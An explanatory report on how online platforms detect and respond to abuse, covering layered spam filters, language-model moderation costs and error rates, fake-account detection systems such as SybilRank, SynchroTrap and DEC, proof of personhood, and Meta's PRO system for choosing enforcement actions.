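| 5 million | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| 100 million | 2 million | 99,000 |

If wrongly flagging a message did as much harm as exposing one person to the attack, acting today would be worthwhile only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 5 million messages. A stolen password is usually much worse than a message in the wrong folder, so the limit is higher. Policies also help because they let engineers restrict a rough filter to, say, messages that contain links.

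The claim also depends on very fast growth. To go from 1,000 to 100,000 victims in a day, an attack has to double about every 3.6 hours. If it reached only 1,000 new people each day, acting today would protect only 1,000 people, and even the filter that checked 1 million messages might do more harm than good. The advice is sound for narrow filters and attacks that spread from user to user, but not for abuse in general.

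### Cheap checks first

Apruzzese and colleagues described Facebook's spam defences as they stood about a decade later. An action passes through four layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them.

1. **Automation:** is a program doing this? This layer also covers visitors who haven't logged in, and it blocks mass testing of the filter.
2. **Access:** did the sender get the account, or other permission to post, legitimately?
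3. **Activity:** does the account behave like an ordinary user's, judging by its speed, its mix of actions and its connections to other people?
4. **Application:** does the content itself break the rules, for example on nudity or hate speech?

All the layers mix hand-written rules with machine learning, but deep learning is most useful in the fourth. Few actions reach it, as Apruzzese and colleagues noted in their slides, so the service can examine each one more closely. Many of the remaining violations come from real people acting on a small scale, whose behavior rarely triggers the first three layers.

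The layers also share information. If the second layer flags an account as suspicious but the evidence is too weak to block it, the third can allow the account fewer actions per hour. A separate component then chooses the response, and a blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer triggered the block.

If each layer independently stopped 90% of abuse, only one abusive action in 10,000 would get through all four. Real layers aren't independent, though. Someone who types spam by hand into a stolen account gets past the first layer and perhaps the second. False positives also add up. If each layer wrongly stopped 0.1% of legitimate actions, the four together would stop about 0.4%, or 20 million of the 5 billion things Facebook users wrote each day in 2011.

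### How platforms build these systems now

Discord, a chat service, still relies on hand-written rules that combine many signals. Miller and Ayu's *Osprey* describes its rules engine, which the company has released for anyone to use. In December 2025 the engine handled about 400 million actions a day. Discord had 2,288 rules and ran about 500 on an average action, or roughly 200 billion rule checks a day. As at Facebook, a rule can call a classifier to get a score, and staff can add rules without reinstalling the software. The social network Bluesky uses the same engine for over 45 million events a day, according to ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*.

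The gaming platform Roblox depends more on machine learning. Roblox (2025) reported that its text filters checked 6.1 billion chat messages a day, handled over 750,000 requests a second and blocked messages within milliseconds. Large models are too slow for this on their own, so its engineers train smaller models to imitate them (distillation) and store the models' numbers less precisely (quantisation).

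Speech is harder to check because listeners hear it immediately. Roblox's voice classifier responds within 15 seconds and has a false positive rate of 1%. The company said that as little as 0.01% of content broke its rules. If the same were true of speech, the classifier would produce about 100 false flags for every correct one. But violations may well be more common in speech, and the first response to a flag is often just an on-screen warning.

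An independent study found weaknesses in the text filter. Researchers recorded about two million messages from four popular Roblox games, according to Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) reports that attempts to groom children were the most common type of harmful message to get past it. Users split harmful content across several messages or tried different wordings until one passed.

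A few users sent most of this content, so the researchers suspected that the filter checked each message without using the sender's history, but they couldn't see inside it to confirm this. If they are right, stored counts like Facebook's could help, since an account that has had ten messages blocked in an hour deserves more suspicion when it sends another. Roblox has also built a system that uses context. According to Khaleej Times' *How safe is 'Roblox' for kids?*, it first ran in "shadow mode", flagging game servers without acting so that people could check its decisions.

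### Language models as reviewers

Large language models can recognise violations that depend on context, but they cost far more to run than a rule or a small classifier. Platforms therefore often use a cheap check to decide which items the language model sees:

average cost per item = cost of the cheap check + share passed on × cost of the language model

Meta (2026) gave figures for such a system, although that system classifies data for privacy rather than finding abuse. Rules settle about 85% of cases in under 10 milliseconds, and a language model handles the other 15% at roughly 400 times the cost. If the rules cost 1 unit per item and check everything first, the average cost is 61 units per item, compared with 400 if the language model checked everything. Sending only 2.5% of items to the language model would reduce the average to 11 units.

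*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system at TikTok. The first stage compares each new video with a collection of known high-risk ones and clears 97.5% of new videos as safe. For the rest, a language model that can also process images answers yes or no to whether the video breaks a rule. The system converts the probabilities of the two answers into a score, so engineers can set a threshold as they would for any classifier.

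In a live test on 12 types of violation, the new system acted on 41% more videos and improved precision by 19%. It reportedly used 1.5% of the compute needed to run the language model on every video. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 2.5% of videos that still reach the model, but the saving is large either way.

The main weakness is that the language model never checks videos that the first stage drops. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but their accuracy tests used only videos the first stage had passed on, so the scores don't include its misses. An attacker could make videos that look unlike any in the collection. TikTok can add new examples quickly, but only after someone has found them.

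Cheaper models may make the first stage less necessary. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a commercial model that returns only a decision and a probability. On a moderation task, its accuracy differed by a statistically significant amount from that of only the best of 14 leading models. Such models respond in 70 to 500 milliseconds and cost about $0.042 per million tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, checking all of Roblox's daily messages would cost about $128,000 a day if each took 500 tokens, including the instructions. The delay may be a bigger obstacle, since even 70 milliseconds is more than Facebook allowed in 2011.

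When abuse is rare, even an accurate language model can flag more harmless messages than harmful ones. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested models on text that people send to chatbots. The best specialised models caught 93–95% of harmful text and wrongly flagged less than 1% of the rest, in under a quarter of a second. One general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and wrongly flagged only 0.3%, but took about three times as long. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than a quarter of gpt-oss-120b's flags would be correct.

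Meta is nonetheless giving language models more of the work. It plans to rely less on outside companies that supply human reviewers, and its new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). One advantage is that a model can consider several events together. In an example from Meta (2026), someone logs in to an account from a new location, changes the password and edits the profile. Each step looks harmless to a person reviewing it separately, but together they suggest a takeover.

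Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta doesn't give the error rates, so mistakes could have fallen from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. The company says it uses a model only after it has consistently done better than existing methods, and that people still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

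*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that people were more accurate than AI models, especially in complex cases. Human reviewers scored 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1 on its accuracy measures. But that study tested older models, and the task was to judge whether videos were suitable to appear beside adverts. The two results may differ because the tasks, the models and the reviewers' training all differed.

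Meta's overall error figures are hard to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For 200 billion items, that could mean almost 200 million wrongful removals. Meta calls this a measure of precision, but the percentage is a share of everything people posted, not of what Meta removed. The report also says that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

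## How do platforms find fake accounts and coordinated groups?

Checking each action as it arrives works less well when every action looks harmless. A new account that likes a local bakery's page at three in the morning is not suspicious by itself. But suppose only one user in 10,000 would like that page in a given hour. Among 1,000 unrelated accounts, the expected number of likes in that hour is 0.1. If all 1,000 like it, somebody is almost certainly controlling them all.

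*Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (@Scale, 2016), a summary of a talk about LinkedIn, describes a system that groups accounts with shared characteristics, then judges whether each group is malicious.

The older approach was to wait for users to complain. Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, employed 14 people full time to deal with fake accounts. It received about 12,000 reports of abusive accounts a day, but only about 5% of the accounts its staff inspected were fake, according to *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012). The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers planted fake accounts on Facebook. Facebook's automated defences caught only 20% of them, and users had already flagged nearly all of those.

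### Spreading trust through friendships

Cao and colleagues built a system called SybilRank that ignores what accounts post and looks only at who is friends with whom. Like TrustRank, the method for finding good web pages, it starts from "seeds" that a person has checked and spreads trust outwards. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them:

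T(v), new = Σ [T(u), old ÷ deg(u)]

The sum covers every friend u of account v, and deg(u) is the number of friends u has. After the last round, SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. Without this division, accounts would score higher just for having more friends, and fakes could raise their scores by befriending one another.

In this invented example, A, B and C are real people who are all friends. X, Y and Z are fake accounts that are all friends, and C has accepted a friend request from X. A is the only seed and starts with 72 units of trust.

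| Account | Friends | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, per friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 72 | 0 | 30 | 12 | 6.0 |
| B | A, C | 0 | 36 | 12 | 21 | 10.5 |
| C | A, B, X | 0 | 36 | 18 | 25 | 8.3 |
| X | C, Y, Z | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Y | X, Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Z | X, Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |

After three rounds, every real account scores at least three times as much as any fake. But trust keeps leaking across the friendship between C and X. If the rounds continued indefinitely, all six accounts would have 5.1 units per friend and the ranking would be useless. SybilRank therefore stops after about log n rounds, where n is the number of accounts, or roughly 20 rounds for a network of 11 million. In a well-connected network, this is long enough for trust to reach most real users but too short for much of it to reach the fakes through a few links.

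Real users can also be poorly connected to one another. Someone in a small town may have no links to the seeds' circle of friends and so receive little trust. To avoid this, the researchers divided Tuenti's network into 595 communities, checked four accounts in each, and used those that passed inspection as seeds.

Researchers ran SybilRank on all of Tuenti's friendships as of August 2011, about 1.4 billion links between 11 million accounts. They then inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, all of which were fake, and a random 100 from each group of 50,000 further up the ranking. About 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake. Reviewing those 200,000 accounts would take Tuenti's staff about 570 hours, whereas finding as many fakes through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

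Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%. Tuenti kept the total number of fakes confidential, so the test doesn't show what share of them SybilRank found. The researchers also excluded very new accounts, because new users have few friends and look like fakes. *Friend or Faux* (2020), a paper on catching fakes early, points out that tests of such methods have often excluded accounts younger than some cutoff between one and six months, which gives fakes plenty of time to do harm.

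### Can fakes make real friends?

SybilRank relies on fakes having few links to real users. If X in the example also befriended A and B, it would score 4.1 after three rounds and A only 3.9, so the fake would outrank the seed. Cao and colleagues proved that, if fakes link to real users at random, the number of fakes that outrank real users grows at most in proportion to g × log n, where g is the number of friendships between fakes and real users. An attacker therefore gains little by creating more accounts and has to befriend more real users.

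Fake accounts may need few friendships with real users to weaken SybilRank badly. In a simulation with 10,000 real Facebook accounts and 5,000 fakes, 1,500 friendships between the two groups were enough, which is fewer than one for every three fakes. SybilRank then ranked a random real account above a random fake only 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Evidence on how fakes connect in practice is mixed. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which most of the fakes' connections were with other fakes. But Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) studied Renren, a Chinese network, in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, and 70% of the fakes detected there reportedly had no links to other fakes. Tuenti may have suited SybilRank unusually well because people could join only by invitation, which linked every fake to whoever had invited it. Even there, some fakes with many real users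 as friends ranked high. A year later, two of SybilRank's creators, Cao and Yang (2013), conceded this weakness in *SybilFence* and proposed adding users' negative feedback to the ranking.

Other systems keep the idea of spreading trust but use more information. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes SybilWalk, which uses known fakes as well as known real users. It calculates the chance that a path starting at an account and moving from friend to friend at random will reach a known fake before a known real user. If the chance is above 50%, it classifies the account as fake. Another system, Íntegro, first predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes. According to Boshmaf (2016), its precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's.

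### Accounts that keep acting together

A method based on friendships is also weak against compromised accounts, which have real friends. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which instead looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same things at about the same time.

The researchers thought attackers behave this way to save money. They control many accounts from a few machines, which they may rent by the hour, and their customers want a certain number of likes by a certain date. In one case, 450 accounts spent a week uploading photos that advertised diet pills, switching among a small set of network addresses. Uploads from 450 ordinary users came from many addresses at scattered times.

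SynchroTrap records each action as a user, a time and an object, such as the page the user liked or the network address they used. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set period, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is

similarity = matched actions ÷ (actions by the first + actions by the second − matched actions)

This is the Jaccard similarity, a standard measure of how much two sets overlap. Suppose one Instagram account follows 20 people in a week and another follows 25, and 18 of these actions match. The similarity is 18 ÷ 27, or 0.67. If only one action matched, it would be 1 ÷ 44, or 0.02.

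The program then links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and treats accounts joined by a chain of links as one group. Two accounts can be in the same group without resembling each other if other accounts connect them. Facebook ignored groups of fewer than about 200 accounts, because its security team had found that nearly all members of larger groups were malicious.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 groups on Facebook and Instagram that together contained more than two million accounts. The last column shows the share of randomly sampled accounts that Facebook's security team confirmed as malicious.

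| Action | Groups | Accounts | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |

Facebook's other defences had missed most of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught, including 76% of those caught through their page likes and 98% of those caught through their logins. The figures don't measure how many coordinated accounts SynchroTrap missed.

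The team also ran SybilRank on Facebook's friendships to see how it would rank these accounts. About 80% of the accounts that installed malicious apps ranked in the lowest quarter, but some of those that uploaded spam photos ranked near the top. The security team examined a sample of the accounts that installed malicious apps and found that only 29% were fake. Attackers had taken over another 64% by using malware or tricking their owners.

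Attackers can evade SynchroTrap by spreading their actions over more time, network addresses or targets. Cao and colleagues calculated a limit on how many accounts could act on the same object in a week without any two looking too similar. With their example of one-hour periods, the limit is more than 10⁴⁹ accounts. The true maximum may be much lower, but the calculated limit offers no practical protection. The service is protected because spreading out actions costs attackers more and delays the likes.

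SynchroTrap is also too slow to stop an attack as it begins, because it took several hours to process each day's data and up to 15 more hours to combine a week's results. Facebook could use SynchroTrap's findings, such as the network addresses an attacker used, to train faster classifiers.

### Judging an account by its surroundings

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a third system, which Facebook uses to classify an account by the people, groups, photos, devices and network addresses connected to it. An attacker can easily change how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send.

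The system, DEC for short, calculates more than 20,000 features of this kind for each account, such as the average age of its friends' accounts and the number of accounts that share its device. Most of the features use data from accounts two steps away, those of friends of friends or members of the user's groups. To limit computation, DEC randomly samples about 50 neighbours when there are more.

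DEC deliberately leaves out an account's own features. In an early experiment, a spam model learned to rely on whether a user had posted a link, and it flagged almost everyone who had. Spammers could also have avoided triggering that feature by putting the web address in a picture.

With 20,000 features, a classifier needs a very large number of labelled examples, and careful labelling by people is expensive. DEC therefore learns in two stages:

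1. A neural network trains on more than 30 million accounts that user reports, simple rules or past investigations had marked as abusive, along with a larger number presumed legitimate. About 90–95% of these rough labels are correct. The network learns to recognise fake accounts, compromised accounts, spam and scams all at once, and in doing so it condenses the 20,000 features into 32 numbers.
2. A much smaller model, made up of seven decision trees, learns from those 32 numbers. It uses only 240,000 accounts, all labelled by trained reviewers.

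In a test on accounts that Facebook's earlier checks had let through, the two-stage version of DEC caught 50% of the abusive accounts with the threshold set for 95% precision, compared with 22% for a neural network trained only on the rough labels. A model that used only each account's own behaviour never reached 95% precision.

That test used equal numbers of abusive and legitimate accounts. If one account in 20 were abusive, which is close to the real share, only about half of the accounts flagged at the same threshold would be abusive. Facebook presumably set a stricter threshold on the live site, where reviewers confirmed that at least 97% of the accounts DEC flagged were abusive. From daily random samples of 20,000 users, the company estimated that 3.8% of active accounts were abusive and that the share would have been 5.2% without DEC.

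Attackers had previously adapted to new detection systems within hours, according to Xu and colleagues, but Facebook had received no reports of them adapting to DEC since its launch. DEC's precision and recall also stayed stable, although the published measurements cover only a month. DEC used 0.7% of Facebook's computing power, but the company says that removing accounts that had been using the site saved more than that.

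### When a chatbot writes the posts

None of these three systems depends on how well an account writes, so fluent AI text doesn't defeat them directly. A thousand chatbots that like the same page within an hour are as easy to spot as a thousand crude scripts. But AI could weaken the assumptions behind these systems. A chatbot that converses convincingly may befriend real users, which would raise its rank in SybilRank and surround it with legitimate accounts in DEC. AI can also give each account its own interests and daily routine, although the attacker still has to pay for network addresses and meet customers' deadlines.

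X has had particular trouble with chatbots that reply to other people's posts. In February 2026 it restricted replies sent through its official interface for software. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), a program can now reply only if the original author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts. X can enforce this rule without recognising AI text, but the rule doesn't affect a bot that imitates a person using the app.

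X also deletes accounts. In April its head of product, Nikita Bier, said it was suspending 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). In July the company announced that it had removed 42,000 chatbot accounts. Bier objected to using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop", according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). At April's rate, X would suspend 42,000 bots in under three and a half hours, so these accounts were a small share of the accounts it removes, though they may have been harder to detect.

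In August, X reported a Chinese "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. To find those posts, Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. Each had posted only two or three times before X suspended it.

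Linvill called the episode a "non-story". It is poor evidence that bots turned Americans against data centres, but better evidence that X's detection works, since X seems to have caught these accounts before anyone noticed them. However, Linvill's search covered only one hashtag, so we can learn little from it about the other 199,800 accounts.

TikTok announced in July that it would test better ways to detect accounts dedicated to AI-generated spam about politics and current events, financial advice and medicine, according to *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026). It makes sense to examine the whole account, because a single AI-made video about a medicine may be legitimate, but hundreds a week are more likely to be spam. TikTok already supports Content Credentials, a technology that, according to ChannelX (2026), shows when someone has generated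 or heavily edited content with AI. Such a label can't show whether an account is fake, because honest people use the same tools.

People were poor at spotting fakes even before chatbots could write well, as Tuenti's reports show. Better writing probably makes fakes harder to spot, and it removes clues such as repeated phrases that simple detectors relied on. Clues from timing, network addresses and connections remain, but they work best on groups. A single account that uses AI to answer strangers, and may belong to a real person, gives a detector far fewer clues.

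### Real people mistaken for bots

Even a precise detector flags many real people when it runs on a huge network. If Tuenti had automatically suspended the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest, about 20,000 real users would have lost their accounts. Cao and colleagues therefore meant the ranking to guide human reviewers and to decide who should face a CAPTCHA. At 97% precision, Facebook's DEC would be wrong about 30,000 of every million accounts it flagged. Facebook lets flagged users pass a challenge or ask for a human review.

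The methods tend to make different mistakes. SybilRank gives low scores to newcomers and people with few friends. SynchroTrap could mistake fans or campaigners for bots if they keep acting together, particularly if they share a network address. Facebook found a few addresses with more than 100,000 daily users each, so a shared address alone is weak evidence. To limit the harm to owners of compromised accounts, Facebook cancelled only the actions, such as likes and follows, that matched the rest of the group's.

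DEC can misclassify people because of the accounts they are connected to. An attacker could exploit this by sending a victim friend requests from many abusive accounts. Xu and colleagues think this would be difficult, because unanswered requests don't count and the victim would have to accept several. They also removed users' age, gender and country from the model so that, for example, it wouldn't penalise young people just because attackers often claim to be young. They found no group for which DEC was significantly less accurate, but warned that retraining could change this.

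X's rule against automation is broader. Bier warned in February that X might suspend any account without "a human tapping on the screen", along with associated accounts, according to PiunikaWeb. After a later wave of suspensions, many users wondered what had changed. Their confusion doesn't prove that X was wrong, since people who run bots complain too. But the rule could also catch someone who schedules posts with an unapproved tool, or a disabled person whose software operates the app for them.

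### Proving that a user is a person

A service can ask users to prove that they are real, so that it doesn't have to infer which accounts are fake. The simplest way is to check a passport or other identity document. Proof of personhood aims to show that an account belongs to a living person who has no other account on the service, without revealing who that person is.

In one design, an organisation checks each person once, using a document or a scan of the face or iris, and puts a secret credential on their phone. When the person joins a service, the phone combines the credential with the service's name to produce a code. The same person always gets the same code on the same service, so the service can detect a second account. Different services get different codes, so they can't find the same user by comparing records. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof shows that the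 code comes from a valid credential without revealing which one.

This protects people from the services they join, but they still have to trust the organisation that checks them. If it keeps their documents or scans, a thief could steal them, and people can't change their irises the way they can change a password. A full identity check is riskier for users because the service may be able to link everything they post to their legal name. That could silence a dissident or someone seeking advice about an abusive partner. Either approach may also exclude people who have no documents or no suitable phone.

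Such checks would make fake accounts more expensive, much as photo ID rules seem to raise the price of phone numbers. An attacker who wanted 1,000 accounts would need 1,000 people willing to sell or lend their credentials. But the checks would do little about compromised accounts, because their owners have already passed. Compromised accounts were the majority in SynchroTrap's sample of accounts installing malicious apps. Checks at registration also wouldn't stop a real person from proving their identity and then letting a chatbot run the account.

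## What should a service do once it suspects abuse?

Facebook's engineers had different remedies for fake accounts, stolen accounts and nuisance users, but it is often uncertain which of these a detector has found. In the Meta paper *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have concentrated on detection and neglected what the service should do next.

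### From a warning to a ban

An enforcement action is whatever a service does about suspected abuse. For a suspicious post, Wilson and colleagues list these options, from mildest to harshest:

1. Do nothing.
2. Add a strike to the author's record.
3. Show the author a warning.
4. Show the post to fewer people.
5. Make the author pass a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, before posting.
6. Delete the post.
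7. Stop the author from posting for a while.
8. Lock the author out of the service for a while.
9. Ban the author permanently.

A service that can only block or allow ignores much of the information in its classifier's scores. Stripe's default settings, for example, block both a payment that scores 75 and one that scores 99, although the higher score indicates a much greater risk. Reducing both false positives and false negatives would require a better classifier, which is slow and difficult to build. But engineers can often reduce the total harm without changing the classifier by adding a milder action for doubtful cases. Most login pages already let most people in, block the most suspicious attempts and ask the rest for a code or a CAPTCHA.

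Challenges work well in doubtful cases because legitimate users are more likely than attackers to pass them. Suppose a service flags 1,000 accounts, of which 900 are abusive, and that 95% of legitimate users pass a challenge but only 30% of attackers do. The challenge would stop 630 abusive accounts and 5 legitimate ones. Disabling all 1,000 would stop 900 abusive accounts and 100 legitimate ones.

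The right response depends on the attacker. A CAPTCHA does little against attackers who pay people to solve it. A code sent to the phone number on the account can keep out a thief who has stolen the password, but not a spammer who registered the account and still controls that number. Logging the account out everywhere stops someone who has hijacked a login session without learning the password.

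Strikes let a service consider past behaviour. YouTube removes a channel after three strikes in 90 days, while Facebook starts with a warning, then restricts some features, then stops the user from posting for increasingly long periods. This gives people who didn't know the rules a chance to learn them, but does much less to deter a spammer who can replace the account for a few cents.

### Choosing the least harmful action

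Services usually choose among these actions with hand-written rules. Wilson and colleagues built a system, Predictive Response Optimization (PRO), that learns to choose instead. Its goal is to minimise abuse while keeping the harm to legitimate users, and other costs, within a budget:

minimise total abuse, subject to total cost ≤ budget

Solving this for every account at once would take too long, so PRO gives each kind of harm a weight and chooses the action with the lowest predicted loss for each account separately. If the only harms are spam and wrongly blocked posts, the loss is

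loss = spam posts + w × legitimate posts blocked

The weight w is the number of spam posts the service would tolerate to avoid blocking one legitimate post. The table gives invented predictions for an account that posts both kinds, perhaps because an attacker and the owner are both using it.

| Action | Spam posts | Legitimate posts blocked | Loss if w = 1 | Loss if w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
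| Show a CAPTCHA | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Disable the account | 0 | 6 | 6 | 30 |

Disabling the account is best if w is 1, but the CAPTCHA is best if w is between about 1.8 and 60. If the service could only disable the account or do nothing, the lowest possible loss at w = 5 would be 30. Adding the CAPTCHA as an option cuts that loss by more than half without any improvement in detection.

The best action also differs between accounts. Suppose another account would post only two spam messages if the service did nothing, and a CAPTCHA would again block half a legitimate post on average. At w = 5, the CAPTCHA would cause a loss of at least 2.5, compared with 2 for leaving the account alone, so the service should do nothing.

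The company sets the budget, and PRO adjusts the weights daily to stay within it. It takes a random sample of the previous day's accounts, predicts what would have happened under many sets of weights, and picks the set that allows the least abuse without exceeding the budget. For example, if the current weights would block 12,000 legitimate posts and the budget is 10,000, PRO has to raise w. This method assumes today's users will behave much like yesterday's.

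### Learning what each action does

PRO trains a separate model for each combination of action and outcome. The example above would need six models, because it has three actions and two outcomes. Each model learns from accounts that received its action, using features such as the account's age, its classifier scores, its network address and the service's earlier actions against it. Engineers can start by training the models on records from the old hand-written rules. PRO then retrains them daily on the results of its own choices, giving more weight to recent data.

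PRO sometimes tries uncertain actions, because if it always chose the action that looked best, it would never detect that another had become better. It does this with a method called Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from each action's range of likely losses and picks the action with the lowest draw.

Suppose PRO predicts a loss of 12.5 for a CAPTCHA, with a standard deviation of 1. For a new warning screen, it predicts a loss of 15, with a standard deviation of 5 because it has rarely tried the warning. If the likely losses are normally distributed, PRO would choose the warning about 31% of the time. If more data confirmed the prediction of 15 and narrowed its standard deviation to 1, that share would fall to about 4%.

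PRO makes some simplifications to run quickly. It leaves out an action's effect on other accounts, so it doesn't count the benefit of banning a spammer to everyone who would have received the spam. It also counts effects only over a fixed period, so it may undervalue an action whose benefits come later.

### Two trials against scrapers

Wilson and colleagues tested PRO on scraping, the automated collection of data from a website or app. Attackers can use scraped data to send targeted spam and phishing messages. Scrapers are hard to detect because they commonly imitate ordinary users, according to Meta's *Protecting user data through source code analysis* (2025).

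In autumn 2023, the team randomly divided suspected scrapers on each network into two groups. They used hand-written rules to choose the action for one group and PRO to choose it for the other. Each group had about 546,000 accounts on Instagram and 495,000 on Facebook. The team counted scraping requests, giving more weight to those that returned more personal information. To measure harm to legitimate users, they counted the days each account was active and the days it filed a bug report, since people who are wrongly blocked may think the site is broken. The table shows averages over 14 days.

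| | Instagram, rules | Instagram, PRO | Facebook, rules | Facebook, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scraping requests per account | 16,700 | 6,830 | 3,540 | 3,380 |
| Days active per account | 2.94 | 2.98 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Days with a bug report per 1,000 accounts | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

PRO reduced scraping by 59% on Instagram but only 4.5% on Facebook. Days active rose slightly on Instagram, and the rise was statistically significant. The other differences in days active and bug reports could have been due to chance.

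Wilson and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, Instagram's old rules were crude. They typically disabled an account if its automation score was high enough and otherwise did nothing. Facebook's rules also considered the account's age, its general abuse score and whether it had recently gone through the recovery process for stolen accounts, and they disabled some accounts and sent others through recovery. Second, the team spent much more effort tuning PRO for Instagram, then copied the system to Facebook.

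On Instagram, PRO could also choose from three more actions: a warning, a CAPTCHA and a code sent by text message. Much of the 59% may therefore have come from having more than one response available, and better hand-written rules might have achieved some of it. The Facebook trial is a closer test of whether PRO beats well-designed rules, and the gain there was small.

The trials provide little evidence about doubtful cases, where milder actions should be most useful. To limit the risk to legitimate users, the researchers included only strongly suspected accounts, which at least one classifier had flagged at a threshold giving 90% precision.

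This also makes harm to legitimate users hard to see. If one account in ten was legitimate and each of those users lost half a day of activity, the average would fall by only 0.05 days, and a small rise among the scrapers could hide it. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with "power users", legitimate people whose heavy use looks automated. There are so few of them that PRO could wrongly enforce against them without much effect on the totals, and so stay within its budget.

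### When attackers learn to pass the test

The paper also describes five occasions on which PRO had to adapt. The most revealing involved a new Instagram warning that told users the service suspected automated activity and blocked further requests until they acknowledged it. In a two-week trial with about 804,000 accounts in each group, adding the warning reduced scraping by 15% without significantly changing how long people spent on the site. PRO selected the warning 13% of the time.

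A month later, PRO was choosing the warning only 4% of the time. Some scrapers had started up again almost immediately after seeing it, which suggests that their operators had programmed them to get past it. A hand-written rule would have kept showing the warning until an engineer noticed the problem. PRO switched to other actions automatically, but it couldn't make the warning effective again, so engineers still have to keep inventing new actions. Scraping fell by 24% over roughly the same month, but there was no control group, so the fall may have had other causes.

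PRO also adjusted to a mistake by Meta's own engineers. One of its challenges asked people to upload photos of their face, and a bug left some of them unable to finish. PRO stopped using the challenge within two days of the bug appearing, after new data showed that it was doing a lot of harm. This wouldn't have freed anyone already stuck.

PRO took longer to learn to use a new action. The team gave it an action on Facebook that logged an account out and then limited it to one device at a time. For about the first month, PRO's choices fluctuated widely, and the group with the new action tended to produce more automated requests than the control group. In the last five days of the trial, it produced 3% fewer. Experimenting on live accounts therefore has drawbacks for both the service and its users.

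In the other two cases, engineers changed what PRO counted as a cost. In one randomised trial, with about 1.28 million accounts in each group, they included spending on text messages, and that spending fell by 80% with no significant change in scraping. PRO reserved texted codes for the accounts on which they worked best and used other challenges elsewhere.

The last change came after signs that PRO was being too harsh on people who used Instagram's mobile website. Engineers made PRO count lost activity there as a harm. Days active on the mobile site rose by 68%, while scraping fell by 12%. However, the engineers considered the problem too urgent for a controlled trial and only compared the week before the change with a week just after it, so something else that changed in between may have affected these figures.

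The case also shows that PRO protects only what its operators measure. It had been able to drive people away from the mobile site as long as its overall figures looked acceptable.

### Changing the product instead

A service can also change its product to make abuse harder for everyone, whether or not a classifier suspects them. At a spam-fighting conference Facebook hosted in 2015, Jonathan Gross, a Facebook engineering manager, advised that product changes are often better than spam classifiers. Facebook had made developer accounts scarce and required extra verification, which raised spammers' costs. The company's summary of the talk gives no measurements, so the advice is only an experienced practitioner's judgement.

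Limiting how many messages each account can send can reduce spam more than improving the classifier. Suppose a spammer's account sends 1,000 messages a day and a classifier blocks 90% of them, so 100 arrive. Improving the classifier to block 95% would reduce this to 50. Limiting each account to 20 messages a day to strangers would reduce it to 20 without a classifier, or 2 with the original one. The spammer could buy more accounts, but with both the limit and the classifier in place, they would need 50 times as many to deliver the same 100 messages.

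Limits like this also work when the service can't read the messages. According to @Scale's *Spam Fighting 2016* (2016), WhatsApp reported reducing spam while introducing end-to-end encryption, which hides messages from the company.

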